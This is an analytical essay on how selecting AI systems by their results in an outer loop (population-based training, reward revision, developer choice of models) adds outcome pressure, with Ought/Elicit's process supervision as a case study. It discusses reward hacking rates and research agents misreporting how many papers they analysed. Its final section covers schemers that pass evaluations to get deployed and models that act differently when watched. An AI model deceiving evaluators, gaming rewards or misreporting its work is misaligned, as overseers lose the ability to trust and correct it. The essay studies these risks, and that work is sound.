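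Researchers have since used population-based training on small language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model at a time, each on four high-end graphics processors, for 66 hours on most tasks. They write that population-based training has seen little use in post-training, and that researchers usually tune their settings from one run to the next. A developer who works this way compares far fewer candidates than the hundreds or thousands in Krueger and colleagues' larger populations, and selects far less often. Based on the pattern in the game, both differences should make unwanted investment less likely.

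Restarting from untrained weights with the winning run's settings discards the winner's learned behaviour, while continuing from its weights, as population-based training does, preserves it. The difference can be large. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on a set of logic puzzles, independent learners with poorly chosen initial settings solved 40.9% on average by the end of training. Replacing weak learners with copies of successful ones raised this to 70.1%, and changing the settings as well raised it to 76.4%. On another set of tasks, new learners that started with the final population's typical settings did better than the original independent learners but worse than the population itself. *Athanor* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that search for training recipes and may start from any checkpoint (saved set of weights) that another agent has produced, so behaviour can persist through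 many rounds of the search.

A person can also examine why a candidate scored well, whereas population-based training selects on the score alone. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave part of this job to a language model. Their system proposes changes to a training run, examines what the resulting model does, and develops new diagnostic tools when the existing ones can't explain a result. Its diagnostics stopped invalid high-scoring versions from becoming the basis for later ones. People still had to approve each training run and confirm each choice of version. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), by contrast, nobody intervenes during the search.

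Understanding a candidate can sometimes increase outcome pressure. Population-based training changes settings at random and keeps what works, while a developer who knows why one version succeeded can make the next succeed in the same way. One informed choice may therefore add more outcome pressure than many rounds of blind selection. Whether this is safer depends on whether the developer can tell when a version succeeded for a reason that should rule it out.

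Developers can also change the approval itself. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments the reward rule never changed, so the outer loop could act only on weights and learning rates. The software-engineering reward that EvoTrainer arrived at was

1.0 × correctness + 0.1 × following instructions + 0.1 × searching before editing + 0.15 × testing after editing

The last two terms reward a way of working. The system arrived at them over successive versions, and raised the last weight from 0.1 because equal weights had produced too many ties between attempts. The resulting model solved 38.2% of the test problems, compared with 33.8% for the best human-designed reward scheme. Searching and testing are sensible habits that an overseer might well approve of anyway, but the system chose to reward them because of how well the versions trained on them performed. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes an outer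 loop that revises the grading criteria during training, to repair criteria that give a misleading signal or none.

If developers revise approval in this way, the results of earlier actions influence which later actions gain approval, even though the inner loop can still have a one-step horizon and the overseer can still score every action in advance. MONA's rule against using observed consequences applies to each action's score, so a developer could obey it every time and still let results shape the approval from one version to the next.

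### When selecting on results reduced cheating

An outer loop doesn't necessarily make models cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one AI agent rewrite the code of a second agent, which used a fixed language model to improve programs. The first agent proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and the system kept the seven that beat the best grade so far. The second agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the outer loop graded its final programs on hidden data.

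The researchers then tested for reward hacking on a different task, writing fast code for graphics processors. They counted cases in which code that looked faster in isolation failed to deliver the expected gain inside a larger program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The comparison covers only 38 cases per agent, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the change. They also found the resulting agents complex and hard to interpret, so a person would have more trouble seeing why one scored well.

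The hidden data are a plausible explanation, because a trick that raised only the visible score would not have helped an agent survive. In Krueger and colleagues' game, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour raised the reward that the outer loop measured. Hidden test data would not help with the loan applications either if nationality were linked to the correct answer in the same way in those data. Selection on results is therefore much less worrying when the trick does not raise the outer loop's measure.

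None of these recent systems puts an outer loop around learners with one-step training and foresight approval, the combination that matters most for process supervision. Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reward final results in the inner loop as well as the outer one, and Srikanth and colleagues don't train weights at all. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues chose settings that worked for both MONA and ordinary training, and didn't tune them towards a particular score.

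The camera gridworld would suit such a test. A researcher could train a population with MONA, select on the reward the agents actually receive, and count how often they put in two boxes. An agent that blocked the camera by chance could then earn more than the others, so the outer loop would copy it. One-step training would meanwhile correct the copies, but only slowly, if the earlier test on a hacking network is any guide. Frequent selection could therefore plausibly spread the hack faster than training removed it.

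## Ought's research assistant: developers who choose a process by its results

Selection by human developers might be safer than the automatic selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because people can ask why a design scored well. Ought, the nonprofit that built the literature-review tool Elicit, is a useful case because it committed to process supervision early and publicly. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in Ought's 2022 manifesto. They now run Elicit as a company, and its customers include several of the largest drug makers.

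### Breaking a question into steps

Ought started by observing that people often trust something without having seen similar things succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. If someone asks whether iron supplements would help them, the system could clarify which supplements and benefits they mean, then search for papers. It would check whether each paper studied people similar to the person asking, whether the study was a randomized trial and whether it had serious flaws. It would discard the papers that fail these checks and summarize the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade each step without knowing whether iron will help.

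Training on outcomes would instead adjust all the steps together to improve the final answer's rating, and the steps could then lose their meaning. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at expert level. One of its networks seems to model how the game changes after each move, but training only required the networks to work well together, so that network need not represent the game in a way people could interpret. Similarly, a screening step tuned on users' ratings could learn to drop sound studies whose conclusions users dislike.

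Stuhlmüller and Byun also had a practical reason to avoid relying on outcomes. For many important tasks, the outcomes arrive too late to use for training. If a model forecasts a vaccine's effects over thirty years, developers can't train it on the outcome until the thirty years are over.

### Leaving a few choices to results

Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two approaches, and gave three examples.

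| System | What people design or judge | What results decide |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The questions that define a good result, such as whether its author is an expert | How much each question counts, fitted to users' ratings |
| Question answering | Separate steps for extracting and summarizing information | Which search queries to write, learned from ratings of the final answers |
| Business adviser | Which actions look good in advance | Which of several similarly good actions to take, according to predicted long-term metrics |

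These designs allow very different amounts of outcome pressure. The search engine has only a few numbers to fit, so users' ratings could make an author's expertise count for almost nothing, but they couldn't add a consideration that nobody had written down. In the question-answering system, the final ratings train a whole neural network, which could learn that people rate an answer highly when the search turns up sources they already agree with.

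The business adviser depends on what Ought calls a black-box predictor. If the predictor picks one of eight acceptable actions, it has little influence over any single decision. But over a thousand decisions, it could move the business far in a direction that no one chose, and the people who approved each action wouldn't know why the predictor had picked it over the others.

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought thought we would probably be "in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based when AI transforms the world, even with small amounts of outcome optimization. They did not say how to measure outcome optimization or how much would be too much.

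### The pull of end-to-end training

Ought acknowledged that keeping the amount of outcome optimization small would be difficult. It called outcome optimization an *attractor*, a state that systems tend to move towards and then stay in. A developer can start with meaningful steps, measure how well the whole system does, and adjust every step to raise that measure. This will almost always improve the system on any one metric. Image recognition and language processing had both gone this way, as end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones. Ought expected strong pressure to do the same to most digital systems, though less if process-based systems were good enough to compete.

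Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that process might be an attractor too, if an advanced system could protect its own structure. For example, one component might propose changing some weights because it improves overall results, and another might reject the change because it would blur the roles of the parts. They admitted that this works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly clear line between parts that have a role and parts that don't.

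Ivan Vendrov, the reader who predicted strong pressure to optimize the whole system for the outcome metric, replied that such a reviewer would work, but asked why maintainers under that pressure would add one. A reviewer is especially hard to justify to them because it makes a difference only when it rejects an improvement they can measure.

Vendrov thought process-based systems were more likely to survive because their parts are reusable. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The general networks are cheaper because many customers share the cost of training them. Another reader pointed out that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, because a system tuned only for results may fail when conditions change.

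In a second reply, Vendrov questioned whether a readable process is easier to predict. Someone who knows what a machine-learning system was optimized for may foresee its failures better than someone who has to read thousands of lines of code. He therefore found it plausible that people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better. This is a fair criticism of very complicated processes. But knowing the metric helps less when the system finds a way to score well that nobody thought of, which is the case process supervision is meant for.

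### What Elicit did

In April 2022, Ought wrote that it was generally not training models end to end on outcome data. Elicit renewed the commitment in October 2023 and bet that process-based systems would come to dominate. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Stuhlmüller argued in Elicit's *Against RL* that reinforcement learning is a blind search that leads by default to reward hacking. He also accepted that any alternative would have to give better answers when it used more computing power.

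Elicit nevertheless depends on models that other companies train largely on outcomes. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller and Byun described how they try to reconcile this with their original aims. A model writes a short program in a language that Elicit designed, with commands for tasks such as screening papers and extracting data. Software then runs the program as written, so paper 9,999 goes through the same process as paper 5. Elicit still fine-tunes some models, but mostly to make large jobs more efficient.

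To explain why the program is needed, Stuhlmüller said he had recently asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had analysed, the general-purpose models' replies indicated that they had not done all 100. He blames training that rewards answers for looking right. The test was informal, but it shows the kind of failure that a fixed program prevents. He also said it is still an open question how much of the solution lies in checking processes and how much in checking outputs.

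People at Elicit design the structure of the work, and outcome-trained models carry out the steps. This arrangement is closer to Vendrov's picture of shared, general-purpose parts than to Ought's original plan, in which each part would learn its own role from human demonstrations and feedback.

The company also relies heavily on results to decide which models and steps to use. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* compared it with two other models. Opus extracted data from papers with 96.5% accuracy, against 89.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In written reports, 62% of Opus's claims had good support, against 54% for the previous best model. Elicit's staff also compared five reports by hand and found no dramatic differences. Elicit then made Opus available to paying customers.

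Elicit measures each step of a systematic review separately. In May 2026 it reported 95% recall for its search, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data, across 994 reviews by the health research organization Cochrane. These scores are based on results, but each measures how well one step does its job, which is what Ought had wanted developers to optimize.

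Elicit launched a more flexible research agent in August 2026, along with a benchmark that scores whole answers on 40 tasks based on reasoning failures in drug development. One task is about whether to run trials on giving cancer immunotherapy earlier in the day, and the answer is graded on how many of 31 weaknesses in the evidence and the decision it identifies. According to Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, the new agent scored 76.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.3%. The agent drafts an answer, a second model criticizes the draft using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model revises it. In preliminary tests without the criticism and revision, Elicit's agent did not beat the others.

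So a company that believes in process uses a step's effect on a score to show that the step is valuable. OpenAI also recommended step labels in mathematics partly because they led to better final answers. A careful overseer would probably approve of the company's step even without seeing any scores.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, says that organizations like to buy things with clean, measurable payoffs, and that the company can't start with problems that have little revenue potential. Its strategy is to make hard-to-check tasks easy to check, with process supervision as one technique among several. This makes the work easier to inspect, but it also creates more results to optimize. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that only keeps improving its user metrics will probably not achieve a mission like Elicit's. The commercial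 pressure Vendrov predicted is therefore real, but Elicit's published choices look like selection among models and workflows, which is a much weaker form of optimization than training the whole system on user ratings.

### Six bits against a million

Counting bits gives a rough measure of the difference in strength. The chain of shops' choice of the best of five handbooks conveys at most about 2.3 bits, and choosing the best of 64 would raise that limit to 6. Elicit's choice among three models conveys at most 1.6 bits, and its decision to keep the criticism step conveys at most 1.

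A training episode that ends in a pass or a fail can also convey up to 1 bit, so a million episodes can convey up to a million bits. The true figure will be lower, because the model's weights won't retain everything and uneven results convey less. If the model passes 90% of the time, each result conveys only about 0.47 bits on average. The total would still be far larger than the 720 bits the chain would add even by picking the best of 64 handbooks every month for ten years.

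The difference matters most for elaborate tricks. Suppose a trick works only if ten yes-or-no features of a handbook are all set the right way. If handbooks are written at random, 1 in 1,024 will contain the trick, and the chance that at least one of 64 does is about 6%. Training on results can build up such a trick piece by piece, if the pieces help along the way, but a single choice among 64 handbooks can only select a trick that one of them already contains.

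Simple flaws are another matter. Suppose 1 handbook in 20 rewards concealment, perhaps because it tells overseers to mark down proposals that mention complications. The chance that at least one of the 64 has this flaw is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

If a flawed handbook scores highest, the chain will adopt it. The chance of this depends on how much the flaw raises the handbook's score. The figures below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the flaw raises a handbook's average score by a fixed amount.

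| Benefit of the flaw to the score | Chance that the winning handbook has it |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | About 29% |
| 2 standard deviations | About 68% |

These calculations treat the handbooks as independent. If the same few people write all of them, flaws will cluster, which raises both the chance that none of the handbooks has the flaw and the risk that many do.

The choice then has a much larger effect than 6 bits would suggest, because the handbook determines what the inner loop rewards. After the chain adopts the flawed handbook, every approval score in the next million episodes can train the AI to leave out bad news. The harm from outcome optimization therefore depends on what it is used to choose as well as on its amount, the focus of Ought's remark, since a small amount can do more harm in choosing the reward than in choosing the colour of a button.

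### Can people explain the winner?

The obvious defence is that people can read the designs. The chain's owner would have to read only the winning handbook, and could reject it after finding the instruction about complications. No one could inspect a million training updates like that. If the owner picks the runner-up instead, the chain loses a little profit but avoids the flaw.

Stuhlmüller also said in the interview that a signal used to train a model has to be very robust, because the model will optimize hard against it, and that spot checks are not enough. If the model is already trained and the aim is only to find its mistakes, he said, an imperfect check can still be useful. A developer who checks 64 finished designs is mostly in the second, easier situation, at least until they start revising the designs to pass the check.

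People can also learn from a result without repeating whatever scored well. In *Against RL*, Stuhlmüller imagines launching an Elicit feature that few people use. He asks whether the team built it badly, whether users wanted it and whether it ran too slowly, and remembers that prototype tests had already ruled out some explanations. He learns what to change and what to leave alone. But a developer who does this takes far more than 6 bits from the results, since that limit assumes the developer sees only which design won.

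Developers sometimes choose an option that scores lower, as DeepSeek did when it accepted slightly lower performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language. Selecting on accuracy alone would not have led to that choice.

The defence is weaker when the component that wins is a model whose workings developers can't read. Elicit's staff can explain why criticism and revision should improve an answer, but they can't explain in the same way why Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Gemini, because the reasons lie in the model's weights and in another company's training. They compared five reports by hand and found nothing decisive, so they relied on the scores. A readable workflow can therefore contain a part that its developers chose almost entirely by results. In Elicit's favour, several of the scores measured whether the evidence supported each claim, so a model that invents evidence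 would do badly on them.

A process that wins on a benchmark may be good mainly at that benchmark, even if people can read its steps. Elicit built both the drug-development benchmark and the agent that leads it. The benchmark rewards answers for listing weaknesses in the evidence, and the second model's guidance covers common reasoning errors in the same field. This may well produce better advice, but the score does not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Elicit plans to keep improving the agent and the benchmark, and each revision made in response to the scores will make those scores less independent as evidence.

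Around 2021, Ought built a tool that displayed everything a language model did during a task. Byun recalled in the interview that reading the steps in order was an inefficient way to check the work. She now favours tests such as changing an input to see whether the conclusion changes. Those tests are useful, but they examine the system's behaviour, so a developer who relies on them is again judging the process partly by its results.

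Elicit has automated part of its software engineering, and its system now writes, tests and merges perhaps 30 to 50 changes a week without a person reading them. Most are simple fixes, and the system calls in a person when it judges that one is needed. Stuhlmüller said the company has to be cautious because models are still not well calibrated about when to call someone in. If developers hand over more of the outer loop to such systems, they will lose the main advantage that selection by people was supposed to have.

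Larger AI companies have stronger tools for optimizing results and more to gain from using them. Stuhlmüller guessed that they often grade final answers against written criteria, some of which reward answers that look like expert reasoning, and that they do little to evaluate the process. He stressed that this was speculation. Chen and colleagues' EvoTrainer (2026) is firmer evidence that rewards can be revised based on results.

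### What developers select for

When developers discard a model because it behaves badly, they also select by results, but against the behaviour that training rewarded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) covers selection by training and selection by developers in one framework. It uses the term *cognitive pattern* for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as a habit of passing tests or a desire for reward. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it, or leads developers to deploy the model that has it.

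Developers can use evaluations that played no part in training to detect problems the reward missed. In an "honest test", for instance, they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model will accept, so developers can identify and reject it even though training on results favoured it. Selecting on outcomes in the outer loop can therefore make a system safer if developers measure something that the inner loop did not.

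The same selection can favour a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well so that developers will deploy it, because deployment serves some other goal. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 80 misbehave in a way the evaluations detect, 15 are trustworthy and 5 are schemers that pass every test. Discarding the 80 raises the share of schemers from 5% to 25%. It also raises the share of trustworthy models from 15% to 75%, so the selection is still useful. But more tests of the same kind won't help further, because the schemers pass them all.

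Real schemers may be less skilful than this, and may fail to recognize a test or have something to gain by revealing themselves. Developers can also make the problem worse if they keep finding bad behaviour and training on material that closely resembles their evaluations. The model may then learn to behave well specifically when someone is evaluating it, or get better at noticing evaluations. *The behavioral selection model* says that this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

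In this framework, process supervision weakens selection for AIs that want particular outcomes, but it also somewhat lowers the measured quality of the outcomes. It does not reduce selection for schemers. A schemer wants to be deployed, so if deployment depends on an overseer's approval of each step, it will propose steps the overseer approves of. This agrees with Byrnes's worry about the treacherous turn. But the framework is a simplification, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that an AI's own reflection might shape its motives more than selection does.

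The framework also suggests that developers may adopt process supervision even if they have no concern for safety. A company that wants an AI to advance AI research over many years can't wait to see the results, so it rewards steps that experts judge to be progress. The better those judgements are, the more closely approval will track the long-term result. An AI trained this way might acquire the goal of AI progress for the company, even though no training update used a measurement of that progress, because the developers designed their approval to track it as closely as they could.
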